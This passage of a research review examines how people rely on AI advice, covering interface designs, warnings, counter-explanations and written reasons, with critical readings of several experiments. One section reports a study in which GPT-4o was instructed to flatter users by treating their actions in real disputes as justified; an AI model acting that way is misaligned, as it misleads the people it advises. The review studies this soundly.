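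Contrary to the paper's conclusion, people made better use of correct advice when they gave their own answer first. They rejected about 41 per cent of the correct advice that contradicted them (40 of 98), which does look like clinging to their own answers. But they gave a wrong final answer despite a correct prediction in only 40 decisions in 1,000, compared with 56 when advice appeared automatically. Perhaps an alert about a disagreement was harder to ignore than an answer that was always on the screen.

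Participants were right 93.2 per cent of the time, compared with 88.3 per cent if they had never switched to the AI's answer and 92.5 per cent if they had always switched. They did better than either rule because they kept most of their right answers and gave up more than half of their wrong ones. However, they beat the AI by only 0.7 percentage points, and people who saw its answer automatically did almost as well. People who switched to a right answer were no more confident in it than people who made mistakes were in theirs, which suggests that many deferred while unsure.

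### Equal accuracy with different mistakes

Two groups can be equally accurate but make different kinds of mistake. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology for yes-or-no judgements, separates sensitivity, which is how well someone can tell "yes" cases from "no" cases, from response bias, which is how readily they answer "yes" regardless of the evidence.

Suppose reviewers look for serious faults in 100 flawed applications and 100 sound ones. The hit rate, H, is the share of flawed applications they flag, and the false alarm rate, F, is the share of sound applications they flag. Sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c) are then

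d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1 and 16 per cent becomes about −1. A higher c means the reviewer needs more evidence before she flags an application.

| Reviewer | Flawed applications flagged | Sound applications flagged | Right overall | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 69 of 100 | 16 of 100 | 76.5% | 1.49 | 0.25 |
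| Dan | 84 of 100 | 31 of 100 | 76.5% | 1.49 | −0.25 |

Clara and Dan are equally accurate and equally good at telling flawed applications from sound ones. But Dan flags nearly twice as many sound applications as Clara, which matters a great deal to the applicants.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, used these measures to compare AI tools that recommend an answer with a "hypothesis-driven" tool, which helps users explore the evidence without recommending anything. Their 290 participants in Britain judged whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words. GPT-4 generated the AI's material in advance, and its recommendations were right 70 per cent of the time. One group had no AI and another had the hypothesis-driven tool. The other three groups received a recommendation alone, with an explanation, or with a way to explore alternatives.

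The groups differed reliably in response bias, but not in accuracy or sensitivity. Compared with people who had no AI, the threshold (c) was 0.19 lower for those who received only a recommendation, 0.34 lower for those with an explanation, and 0.21 lower for those with a way to explore alternatives. It was 0.09 lower for those with the hypothesis-driven tool, which could be due to chance. People who knew more about this kind of puzzle were better at it, but their knowledge had no detectable effect on their threshold.

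If Clara lowered her threshold by 0.34, she would flag about 80 flawed applications instead of 69, but also about 26 sound ones instead of 16. Her overall accuracy would stay at about 77 per cent, so a foundation that tracked only accuracy wouldn't notice the change.

The lower threshold, which Benk and Miller call a "hidden bias", may not be a fault. Their participants were reluctant to say that a theme was present, so the recommendations may have moved them towards a more even balance. Whether that is an improvement depends on which mistake is worse. The advantage of the hypothesis-driven tool is also uncertain, since its threshold differed from that of the plain recommendation by only 0.10, which could be chance. Decisions with it also took longer, averaging 48.5 seconds compared with 28.9 for the plain recommendation.

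It is also unclear whether participants' own standards of evidence changed. If the AI recommended "present" more often than they would have chosen it themselves, following it on some puzzles would lower their measured threshold even if they judged the words as before. Giving them a few more puzzles without recommendations would help to distinguish this from a changed standard, which should persist after the advice stops.

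## Showing users where they and the AI disagree

The physicians who classified heart sounds had recorded their own answers moments before abandoning them. Recording a first answer lets the software compare it with the AI's suggestion, but doesn't make anyone look back at that answer. Social psychologists have tested what happens when people have to compare what they said earlier with what they did.

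### Confronting people with their own inconsistency

In hypocrisy experiments, people argue publicly for something they believe in, then recall times when they did the opposite. Unlike participants in induced-compliance experiments, who argue against their own views, they say only what they think, so any discomfort comes from how they have behaved.

In *Inducing Hypocrisy as a Means of Encouraging Young Adults to Use Condoms*, Stone, Aronson and colleagues (1994) had 72 sexually active students prepare a talk urging others to use condoms. Half delivered the talk on video, supposedly for use in schools. Half of each group also went over times they hadn't used condoms themselves. Afterwards, everyone could buy condoms cheaply.

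Of the students who both made the video and recalled their lapses, 83 per cent bought some, compared with 50 per cent of those who only recalled lapses, 33 per cent of those who only made the video and 44 per cent of those who did neither. Each group had 18 students, so the difference between 83 and 50 per cent is 15 people against 9, and the size of the effect is very uncertain.

A 1997 follow-up by Stone and colleagues suggests that what people do about the discomfort depends on the options they have. Most of the confronted students donated to a homelessness charity when that was the only good deed on offer, but most bought condoms when they could do either.

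### What an equivalent interface would need

To recreate this situation, software would need four things:

- The user's own view, recorded before she saw the AI's. This takes the place of the video.
- The suggestion she accepted, which takes the place of the lapse.
- A display that puts the two together, since neither half of the procedure did much alone.
- An easy way to revise the decision, which takes the place of the condoms on sale.

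For the grant reviewer, this could be a message just after she accepts the tool's recommendation on line 23. It would show that she rated the application 8 out of 10 that morning and has now rejected it, with a button to reopen the decision. If the button leads to the form that her supervisor reads, she may let the rejection stand and tell herself that it was only a small grant.

The analogy is imperfect because the students had no doubt that condoms were a good idea, whereas the reviewer's morning rating may be wrong. If she has since found a real fault in the budget, the message presents her as inconsistent when she has simply learned something. It would be better to ask for her current rating first and show the message only if that rating still conflicts with what she has just done.

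The experiments on displaying disagreement test at most parts of this design. They fall into three groups, depending on whether the screen compares the user's judgement with the AI's, one AI assessment with another, or reasons for an answer with reasons to doubt it.

### The user's judgement against the AI's

People don't necessarily keep their own answer when they see it next to the AI's. In the stock-ranking experiment, the interface showed both rankings, and users still moved towards the AI's. In the face-matching experiment, people who saw the model's answer only when it contradicted theirs kept most of their correct answers, but also rejected much of the model's correct advice.

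In *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) break disagreements about graduate admissions into smaller ones about each aspect of the application, such as grades. The user gives an overall judgement and states how far each aspect counts for or against the applicant. The AI does the same for its own prediction. The system shows where the two differ, and the user and the AI discuss those points in a chat, after which either can revise their view. A language model conducts the conversation, but a separate prediction model makes the AI's assessments.

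This could help the reviewer who defers because she is unsure. If she learns that she and the tool disagree only about the budget, she can reread the two pages on it instead of choosing between two verdicts.

In an evaluation that Ma and colleagues describe as exploratory, the deliberating system improved both appropriate reliance and task performance compared with a conventional assistant that explains its predictions. This overall result doesn't show whether people avoided more bad advice or rejected less good advice. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the discussion, because people who have to judge an application aspect by aspect may do better even without a discussion afterwards.

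If the AI can revise its view, a user who argues well for a wrong answer could lead it to abandon a right one, and the interface would then no longer show the disagreement.

### One AI against another

Software can also show disagreement without knowing what the user thinks, by adding a second source of advice. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) tested this in three preregistered experiments. When a second opinion always accompanied the AI's recommendation, people followed wrong recommendations less often but also rejected right ones more often, whether the second opinion came from a person or another AI. When people could choose when to ask a peer, they sometimes followed fewer wrong recommendations without rejecting more right ones.

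One would expect this trade-off if people treat disagreement as a general warning. When two AIs contradict each other on a yes-or-no question, one must be wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which.

*More Isn't Always Better* extends this to panels of AIs. In its main study, 260 Japanese-speaking crowd-workers each made 50 predictions about strangers' incomes, reoffending or dating choices, with advice from one, three or five AIs. The AIs were real but simple models (decision trees, each right on exactly 70 per cent of cases), and GPT-4o wrote their explanations. The table shows what participants did when their initial prediction differed from that of the AI or the majority of the panel.

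| Task | Outcome | One AI | Three AIs, all agreeing | Three AIs, one dissenting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Good advice rejected | 41% | 10% | 54% |
| Income | Bad advice avoided | 49% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | Good advice rejected | 64% | 46% | 69% |
| Reoffending | Bad advice avoided | 73% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | Good advice rejected | 58% | 41% | 63% |
| Dating | Bad advice avoided | 56% | 32% | 65% |

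People rejected bad advice more often when one panel member dissented than when the panel was unanimous, by 33 to 39 percentage points. They also rejected good advice more often, by 22 to 44 points. On the income task, the increase was 39 points for bad advice and 44 for good advice, so a dissenter would improve decisions only if the majority were right in fewer than 47 per cent of its disagreements with the user (39/(39 + 44)). On the other two tasks, the threshold is about 60 per cent. These thresholds are approximate because they are calculated from averages of individual participants' rates.

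The difference between unanimous panels and panels with a dissenter seems to come mostly from the unanimous ones, which made people far more willing to give up their own answers, right or wrong. People who saw a panel with a dissenter behaved much like people who had a single AI adviser, especially when predicting reoffending and dating choices. The paper emphasises the dissenter's role in relieving the pressure to conform.

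That comparison and the paper's own share a weakness. Dissent arose wherever the models happened to differ, rather than being randomly assigned. Those cases were presumably harder, whereas the single-AI figures cover easy and hard cases together. People may have resisted the majority partly because the cases themselves looked doubtful.

The case for a dissenter is even weaker with five AIs. On the reoffending task, when one of the five dissented, people accepted good advice 35 per cent of the time, down from 68 per cent. They avoided bad advice 50 per cent of the time, down from 58 per cent, though that difference could be due to chance. When the panel split three to two, people's final answers were no more accurate than their first ones on any task.

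Participants' comments suggest that panels influenced them both by seeming informative and by creating pressure to conform. One wrote that the majority "seemed more correct", and another "felt I had to go along". However, average ratings of pressure from the AIs never exceeded 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. In a second study with 88 new participants, giving three-AI panels human faces, names and a conversational tone produced no reliable change in how people used the advice. If the panels worked mainly through social pressure, making them more like people would probably have had some effect.

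### When showing disagreement changed nothing

The used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared people who could see disagreements between an AI's assessments with people who couldn't. Its 240 participants, recruited in Germany and Austria, each judged whether the prices of 16 used cars were reasonable. The same model, GPT-5.1, had assessed every car three times, once from the photographs, once from the technical specifications and once from both together. Some participants saw only the combined verdict, while others also saw the separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications.

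The researchers chose the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75 per cent of the time, whether or not the partial verdicts agreed.

| Partial verdicts | Outcome | Hidden | Shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagree | Good advice rejected | 31.2% | 30.6% |
| Disagree | Bad advice avoided | 46.2% | 46.7% |
| Agree | Good advice rejected | 29.2% | 20.0% |
| Agree | Bad advice avoided | 37.5% | 25.0% |

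Participants gave no answer before seeing the advice, so these figures include mistakes they would have made anyway.

Showing disagreement had almost no effect. Showing agreement made people follow the combined verdict more often, even though agreement did not indicate that it was right. Their accuracy on those cars rose by 9.2 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 12.5 points when it was wrong. Because the AI was right three times out of four, the net gain on those cars was 3.8 points (0.75 × 9.2 − 0.25 × 12.5 ≈ 3.8). With the same changes in behaviour, people would have become less accurate if the AI had been right less than about 58 per cent of the time.

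### Why the results differ

The car and panel experiments contradict each other less than they seem to, because they make different comparisons. The panel study compares split panels with unanimous ones. The same comparison in the car experiment gives a similar pattern, as people who saw the partial verdicts avoided 46.7 per cent of bad advice when the verdicts disagreed and 25.0 per cent when they agreed. But comparison with people who couldn't see the partial verdicts shows that the display produced this gap by making people more likely to follow advice when the verdicts agreed, rather than warier of it when they disagreed. Much of the dissenter's apparent effect in the panel study may likewise come from unanimous panels being more persuasive.

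This doesn't explain why second opinions made people more cautious in Lu and colleagues' experiments. One plausible reason is that a second opinion leaves the user to settle the conflict, whereas the car display also gave a combined verdict. If the photographs suggest a fair price, the specifications suggest an inflated one and the overall verdict is "overpriced", users may assume that the AI has already weighed the conflicting evidence.

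The car buyers may also not have looked at the partial verdicts or known how to interpret them. The researchers didn't record whether people read them, whereas participants in the panel study had to pick out the features each adviser had highlighted. The verdicts based on photographs also tended to favour a reasonable price, so a conflict with the specifications may have looked routine. Participants never learned whether they had been right, so they couldn't find out whether conflicts mattered.

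Another possibility is that people could already tell which cars were difficult. Even when the partial verdicts were hidden, people overrode wrong advice somewhat more often on cars where the verdicts conflicted. This evidence is weak because each category had only eight cars with wrong advice.

A useful experiment would show all participants the same disagreements and vary both whether a combined verdict follows and whether the screen explains how often the AI is wrong when its assessments conflict. Showing the reasons for each assessment isn't a safe substitute for explaining the error rate. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites a study in which adding the individual models' explanations to a plain notice of disagreement could increase over-reliance.

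### Reasons to doubt an answer

A counter-explanation gives reasons why the AI's own answer may be wrong. Unlike a bare disagreement, it gives readers with some relevant knowledge an objection they can check. Objections should tend to be weaker when the answer is right, because an objection to a wrong answer may identify the actual error.

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested counter-explanations that appeared only when users trusted the AI highly. People with degrees answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed cases from lists of symptoms. Each participant answered 30 problems, each before seeing a simulated AI's answer and confidence. After every problem, they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

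Doctors' trust in the AI was a good predictor of their mistakes. They switched to 26 per cent of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8 per cent when it was lower. They rejected 68 per cent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40 per cent otherwise.

When a participant's last trust rating was above 8, the system added one or two reasons, written by GPT-4o, why its answer might be wrong. Over-reliance at moments of high trust was 10 to 23 per cent lower than among participants who never saw these reasons, across three settings (science questions with a well-calibrated AI, science questions with an overconfident one, and diagnoses). Final answers were also more accurate.

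The evidence on rejected good advice is indirect. Srinivasan and Thomason add the rate of rejected good advice to the rate of accepted bad advice, and this total fell by 19 to 36 per cent. In the setting where over-reliance fell by only 10 per cent, the total fell by at least 19 per cent, so people there must also have rejected good advice less often. In that setting, at least, the result was better than those from second opinions or dissenting AIs.

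The groups were small, though, with 30 people per condition for the science questions and 20 for the diagnoses. The comparison also includes only moments when participants reported high trust. Seeing objections may change who reports high trust later, so the two sets of moments may not be fully comparable.

Some of the benefit may come from slowing people down. In a separate test, a forced 10-second pause at moments of high trust, with no added reasons, also reduced inappropriate reliance. Showing counter-explanations on every problem was less effective than showing them selectively. With the overconfident AI, it left highly trusting users worse off than showing none. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people stop reading the counter-explanations closely.

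A repeat of the science task used a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and 60 participants. The model worked through each question ten times and gave its most common answer. For a counter-explanation, it reused the reasoning from an attempt that had reached the other answer, if there was one. When trust was high, people with this system accepted 42.4 per cent of the wrong advice that contradicted them, against 56.4 per cent in the control group. When trust was low, the system showed reasons *for* its answer instead, and rejection of good advice fell from 65.1 to 44.4 per cent.

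In this version, a counter-explanation could appear only if the model had given different answers on different attempts. Seeing one was therefore a sign that the model's answer was uncertain, and that sign may have helped people as much as the reasons in the counter-explanation did.

To use the method at work, the foundation would have to keep asking reviewers how much they trust the tool. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from earlier interactions, and none reliably identified moments of high or low trust. Reviewers also rarely learn whether a decision was right, so their trust might be a poorer guide than it was in an experiment where people got this feedback after every problem.

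### Shared values and a different decision

Advice can also conflict with a user's decision while appealing to her values. Researchers have built value comparisons into writing tools, but *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) studied which advisers people prefer. The 121 participants, from the United States and Britain, completed a values questionnaire, then read eight everyday dilemmas with prewritten replies from three AI advisers.

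One dilemma was whether to attend a close friend's birthday party or stay at home and prepare a work presentation. For someone who puts caring for others above achievement, the advisers would reply as follows:

| Adviser | Recommendation | Reason | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares decision and values | Go to the party | Being there shows that you care | 31% |
| Shares only the decision | Go to the party | Turning up strengthens your reputation | 29% |
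| Shares only the values | Stay at home | Caring also means not overextending yourself | 40% |

The last column gives each adviser's share of all choices across the eight dilemmas when participants said which adviser they would want to ask. Park and colleagues suggest that people may value an alternative to their own decision if it rests on values they endorse. If so, users might consider an interface's objections more fairly when it frames them in terms of the users' own values.

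A simpler explanation is that people preferred an adviser who agreed with them, but the questionnaire often mispredicted their decisions. Participants never said what they would do in each dilemma, and the researchers inferred the "shared" decision from the questionnaire. Only one of the three advisers recommended the other option. If the questionnaire was wrong 40 per cent of the time and people always chose an adviser who agreed with them, that adviser would get 40 per cent of the choices and the other two would share 60 per cent, which is almost exactly what happened. Between the two advisers who recommended the inferred decision, sharing the participant's values made no detectable difference (31 against 29 per cent).

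Adding a fourth adviser who recommends the other option and appeals to the other value would help separate these explanations. So would asking people for their own decision first. For now, the result is weak evidence that people want to be contradicted.

The preference also didn't last. When participants considered using the advisers for new tasks, without seeing their recommendations, the balance moved 12.9 percentage points towards the adviser who shared both decision and values, relative to the one who shared only values. The dilemmas have no right answers, so the experiment can't show whether such an adviser would lead people to avoid bad advice or reject good advice.

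### A proposal to prolong the conflict

Deliu (2025), in *Cognitive Dissonance Artificial Intelligence (CD-AI)*, proposes an interface designed entirely around disagreement. A user who asks whether AI should have legal personhood would get the strongest case for and against it, with no conclusion. The system would then ask which argument most challenges her beliefs and how new evidence would change her position, before prompting her to form her own view. It would adjust the difficulty to her tolerance for ambiguity and let her ask for help reaching a conclusion.

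Deliu proposed Cognitive Dissonance AI in a position paper at a 2025 workshop. The paper reports no experiment, and Deliu calls for controlled comparisons of the system with ordinary AI answers and with people reasoning alone.

The system may not produce the cognitive dissonance it is named after. Two opposing arguments on a screen cause dissonance only if one of them conflicts with something the user believes or has done, so the system would need a record of her view, as the hypocrisy design does. Even then, she could relieve the discomfort by deciding that the AI is useless, much as the employees in Ansari and Ghasemaghaei's study became averse to an AI that contradicted them. Deliu recognises that pushing users too hard may alienate them, and that prolonged doubt could be dangerous when decisions are urgent, as in medicine.

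Withholding a conclusion stops users from following good advice as well as bad, and a test would need to measure that loss. If the grant tool is right 80 per cent of the time and the reviewer 70, reading two well-made arguments would have to raise her accuracy by 10 percentage points just to match accepting every recommendation.

Some questions also have a well-supported answer, and equally polished arguments for opposing sides would make these questions look more open than they are. Deliu proposes fact-checking to prevent this. But the system would then have to decide which disputes are settled and give users the kind of verdict it is designed to withhold.

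## Warnings, value comparisons and written reasons

An interface can also leave the AI's suggestion on the screen and add a warning, a comparison of values or a request for written reasons. The foundation could warn its reviewer with a banner over the screening tool reading "This tool can make mistakes". It could show her a chart of how much more weight the tool puts on an applicant's track record than she does. Or it could require her to write down why she is accepting the tool's rejection of line 23.

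The banner applies equally to all forty applications, and the chart describes a general difference that may not be relevant to line 23. Only the written reason concerns a specific suggestion, but the text box is empty, so the reviewer still has to find the conflict herself.

### Warnings about mistakes people can see

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested such warnings in three experiments with 616 people in total. Participants used images of tissue samples to judge whether patients had a disease, following a simple rule based on whether dark or light cells were more common. The disease, the images and the AI were all fictitious. The AI repeatedly made one kind of mistake, flagging healthy patients as ill for some participants and missing ill patients for others. After judging 60 images with the AI's advice, participants judged another 25 without it.

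Participants classified the last 25 images without the AI, so their answers show what they had learned from it. A participant who had merely complied with the AI could go back to applying the rule. If she kept making the AI's mistakes, she had probably adopted part of its way of classifying the images, which is closer to private acceptance.

In the first experiment, some participants read that the AI was wrong 20 per cent of the time, others that it was right 80 per cent of the time, and a third group read neither. People who read about the errors followed fewer wrong suggestions and picked up less of the AI's bias than people who read about the accuracy. The two descriptions are equivalent, so the error wording probably worked by making people look for mistakes. Its advantage isn't firmly established, though, since Vicente and Matute cite earlier experiments on a different task in which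 both descriptions made people less likely to accept an AI's recommendations, with no difference between the two.

In the second experiment, a general warning about errors and biases in AI also reduced the bias people acquired. The third experiment added a group that read the warning but classified all the images without AI. The warning again gave some protection, but people who had the AI's advice still made more errors than those who worked alone.

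### Warnings about an AI that takes the user's side

A much larger experiment tested warnings about flattery. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real dispute from their lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. Participants saw either no label or one of three banners above the chat. The first said only that the chatbot was AI. The second added that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the third also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

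The first banner had no detectable effect. The table shows how the other two changed people's answers after the chat, compared with no label. Effects are in standard deviations, and the last two rows include 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| | Warning about agreement | Warning about agreement and harm |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the AI | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived objectivity of the AI | −0.11 | −0.11 |
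| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Intention to repair the conflict | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the labels changed how people saw the AI without reliably reducing its influence. But they had decided in advance to call a label ineffective only if the confidence interval excluded an improvement of 0.15 or more. Only one of the four results in the last two rows meets that standard, the one for the harsher warning and repairing the conflict, so the other three are inconclusive.

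The contrast between perception and influence is also less sharp than the title suggests. The labels lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 and people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 or 0.09. Only the first effect was statistically significant, but the two are nearly the same size. And because every participant talked to the flattering AI, the experiment can't show how much the flattery influenced them in the first place. If it had strengthened their belief that they were in the right by only 0.2 standard deviations, a reduction of 0.09 would be almost half of that.

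Unlike the tissue-sample AI, this chatbot agreed with the user. Someone who already believes she was right in a quarrel, and hears the same from a chatbot, has no contrary judgement to fall back on. If she heeds the warning and disregards everything the chatbot wrote, she still has her original opinion, and a banner about chatbots gives her no particular reason to doubt it. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about people who adopt suggestions they disagree with.

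The labels didn't change how understood, validated and cared for people felt, so Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery works through feelings. They also suggest that people may accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects themselves. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiment didn't test either.

### When a warning gives people something to check

The tissue-sample results also seem to conflict with those of Williams-Ceci and colleagues, who found that warning writers about biased autocomplete didn't detectably reduce the shift in their opinions. The results may differ because a warning helps when people are already able to spot a mistake and only need a reason to look for it.

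A participant who doubts the tissue-sample AI can look at the cells. A writer who doubts autocomplete can check each sentence, but not the points it left out. Someone who doubts a flattering chatbot would need the other person's side of the story, which isn't on the screen.

This explanation fits the results after the fact, and the experiments differ in other ways. Vicente and Matute counted mistakes over dozens of similar decisions, while the other two experiments measured opinions after a short writing task or conversation. A warning could also have an effect on opinions that was too small for those two experiments to detect. One direct test would be to repeat the tissue-sample experiment with some images so evenly mixed that participants couldn't tell which cells were more common. If the explanation is right, the warning should help much less with those images.

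### Displaying the AI's values

A chart of an AI's values is more specific than a warning because it shows which way the AI might lean. Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, tested such a chart with 149 people from India and the United States. They made the chart by asking GPT-4o 15 questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international opinion survey, at least ten times each. Its answers rated family and work as very important and politics as not at all important.

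Participants then wrote two short texts with autocomplete from the same model. The first was about a favourite food or holiday. The second was either about a favourite celebrity or an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. The four conditions differed in what participants did before writing.

| Before writing | People | Share of the text from the AI | Suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
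| Saw no chart | 40 | 36.4% | 8.7% |
| Saw the AI's values | 39 | 23.8% | 7.7% |
| Answered the 15 questions, then saw the AI's values | 34 | 29.7% | 6.5% |
| Answered the 15 questions, then saw both sets of values side by side | 36 | 32.2% | 6.5% |

The abstract reports that seeing the AI's values reduced reliance, meaning the share of the final text that came from the AI, by an average of 20 per cent. This reliance wasn't necessarily over-reliance, since nobody had shown that the AI's words made the texts worse. The reduction varied widely, and only people who saw the AI's values without first answering the questions themselves used significantly less of its text. None of the three groups accepted a significantly smaller share of the suggestions.

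Showing the AI's values side by side with the user's own had no detectable added effect. People who saw this comparison took more text from the AI than either of the other groups that saw its values, but these differences could be due to chance. Gao and colleagues suggest that the comparison may have made the AI seem more like a person and so more trustworthy, or that people dismissed a bar chart as too crude a picture of their values.

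Even the one significant reduction is uncertain. An overall test found no significant difference in reliance among the four groups (p = .127). The test behind the significant result also treated the 158 texts from 79 people as if each came from a different person. Someone who uses a lot of autocomplete in one text will probably do so in the next, so a second text from the same person is weaker evidence than a text from someone new. If the correlation in reliance between people's two texts was above roughly 0.4, the result would no longer meet the researchers' own significance threshold.

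The AI's suggestions also had little to do with the values on the chart. Gao and colleagues had GPT-4o classify all 21,557 suggestions that participants saw. At least 65 per cent were neutral towards each of the 15 value statements, and for most statements the figure was far higher. Suggestions contradicted a statement less than 1 per cent of the time. Learning that politics ranked low among the AI's values would not have helped a writer decide whether to accept its suggestions about her grandmother's cooking.

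If the chart did make people write more of their own text, it probably worked as another kind of warning, a general reminder that the AI isn't neutral. That would explain why adding the user's own values didn't help. People whose values differed more from the AI's used less of its text, but this doesn't establish that they noticed conflicts, because the analysis didn't adjust for country. Indian participants used much more of the AI's text than Americans did (44.0 against 17.7 per cent). If their answers were also closer to GPT-4o's, the difference between countries alone could produce the association.

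### Requiring a reason for each decision

Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, published in September 2026, moved the request to the individual suggestion. They ran their experiment as a class exercise in a data science course at an American university. Students had 20 minutes to write a short proposal for analysing educational data. GPT-4.1 then produced eight suggestions for improving each proposal, of which the researchers had designed four to be sound and four to be flawed. The flawed ones recommended:

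- a made-up or misapplied theory with invented references
- an irrelevant source of data
- an illogical interpretation of the possible results
- a structure that didn't suit a proposal

The main comparison involved 129 students. One group accepted or rejected each suggestion, while the other also had to write a brief reason for every decision. Both groups saw a standard notice that AI-generated content can include mistakes.

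| | Decision only (65 students) | Decision with a reason (64 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

Students who had to give reasons adopted flawed suggestions less often, by 24 percentage points, with no sign that they rejected more of the sound ones. In the first cognitive forcing experiment, by contrast, the extra steps seemed to make people somewhat less willing to follow good advice as well as bad.

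In signal detection terms, if accepting a sound suggestion is a hit and accepting a flawed one is a false alarm, these averages imply that sensitivity (d′) rose from about 0.5 to 1.3. The threshold for accepting (c) rose only from −0.63 to −0.43. So students mainly got better at telling sound suggestions from flawed ones, and became only slightly more reluctant to accept suggestions.

Making students decide on each suggestion separately didn't seem to make them less likely to accept all eight. In a third group, students could accept all eight at once, and 32 per cent did, almost the same share as among those who had to decide on each one. A technical error prevented students in the third group from choosing several suggestions individually, so only the 32 per cent figure is usable for that group.

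Tao and colleagues conclude in their discussion that having to articulate a reason made the difference. They are rightly more cautious in their limitations section, since writing reasons also takes longer and the request itself may suggest that some of the advice is bad. They argue that mere suspicion would have lowered the uptake of sound suggestions as well. This rules out indiscriminate suspicion, but suspicious students may have read every suggestion more carefully and accepted those that still seemed sound. Tao and colleagues propose a group that has to write something unrelated to the suggestion's merits, which would help to separate the effect of giving reasons from that of spending more time.

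The benefit would also be smaller with a better AI. If only 10 of 100 suggestions were flawed and students accepted them at the same rates, they would write 100 reasons to keep out two or three flawed suggestions (24 per cent of 10). Tao and colleagues warn against treating their acceptance rates as estimates of everyday behaviour, but writing the reasons would take the same effort however good the AI was.

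### What the reasons contained

Many of the students' reasons had little substance. When they accepted a flawed suggestion, they most often wrote a vague endorsement such as "worth adding" or "it's reasonable". Others relied on a general rule, like the student who accepted the dubious theory because "extra evidence always nice". Some repeated the benefits stated in the suggestion, such as better flow. Reasons for rejection could have just as little substance, and some students wrote "Not really necessary" for all four flawed suggestions.

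Students who rejected the illogical interpretation most often said that its logic was wrong (22 of the 64). Those who rejected the dubious theory were less likely to identify its flaw. Only 14 mentioned a factual error, while 24 objected that the theory contradicted their argument or was irrelevant to it. Of those 24, 18 gave no other reason. One asked why she should offer evidence against her own side.

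These 18 students rejected a bad suggestion because it conflicted with their own position, without noticing that the theory was false or misapplied. They might have accepted a false theory that supported their argument, or rejected a genuine one that challenged it. Checking a suggestion against one's own view is useful only when that view is more reliable than the suggestion.

Several of the students who caught the error drew on what they already knew about theories of learning, so Tao and colleagues suspect that requiring reasons mostly helps people who are already well prepared. They couldn't test this because the exercise was anonymous and nobody had measured the students' knowledge beforehand. They also didn't assess whether the revised proposals were any better.

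Written reasons are weak evidence that someone agrees with a recommendation she accepts. A student who wrote "it's reasonable" may have meant it or just needed to fill in the box. The reviewer who thinks line 23 deserves funding could still write "budget lacks detail". Writing that reason might even help persuade her, as may have happened to the students in the dissonance replication who had to write arguments for higher fees. Asking her for the best reason *against* accepting the recommendation would avoid making her argue for it, but Tao and colleagues didn't test this.

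It also matters which decisions require a reason. Tao and colleagues asked students for one whether they accepted or rejected a suggestion, so neither choice was easier. The foundation's reviewer fills in a form only when she overrides the tool, which makes accepting easier and could produce the compliance that asking for reasons should reduce.

### Questions written by an AI

An interface can also prompt the user with questions about the suggestion, instead of asking her to give a reason in her own words. *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) compared six kinds of decision support: reflective questions generated by an AI, text explanations, visual explanations, confidence levels, requests for the user's own confidence estimates, and charts of past performance. The 108 participants answered 20 questions about planning meals for people with diabetes. They answered each one alone, then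 with the AI's answer, and then with one of the six aids as well.

When the AI was wrong, people changed 94 of their 203 initially correct answers (46 per cent) to wrong ones after seeing its answer. When it was right, they corrected only 200 of their 481 initially wrong answers (42 per cent). Overall accuracy rose from about 65 per cent on the first answer to 68 per cent on the second, although the AI alone was right about 78 per cent of the time.

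The reflective questions didn't produce a significant gain in accuracy (p = .302). With only 18 people per aid, the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect, so this isn't good evidence that such questions don't work. The published results also don't establish the abstract's suggestion that the questions may have made decisions worse. Participants rated the questions as less easy and less useful than text explanations.

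It is unclear whether the questions also reduced trust in the AI. The paper's text reports a significant fall in trust for the reflective questions, but the results table gives the same significance level for the performance charts and shows no significant fall for the questions. Chen and colleagues may have switched the labels in the text or the table.

### Showing writers how closely they follow the AI

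It is harder to ask a writer for separate decisions and reasons when she has read an AI's draft and is writing her own version. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, instead propose showing writers how closely their text resembles the AI's. They began by testing four measures of similarity with 47 people, who each wrote two texts about an O. Henry short story, one of them with an AI suggestion on the screen.

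The simplest measure, Jaccard similarity, looks only at which words the texts share:

Jaccard similarity = different words that appear in both texts ÷ different words that appear in either text

"The budget lacks detail" and "The budget needs detail" share three of their five distinct words, so their similarity by word overlap is 0.6. The other measures compare the sentences' grammatical structure and word use, their meaning, and whether they are positive, negative or neutral.

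A person's text may resemble an AI's simply because both are about the same story. Welzel and Vincent therefore also compared the AI suggestion that some people had seen with the texts that others wrote without AI.

| Similarity to the AI's suggestion | Had not seen it | Had seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 0.093 | 0.108 |
| Structure | 0.025 | 0.042 |
| Meaning | 0.642 | 0.676 |
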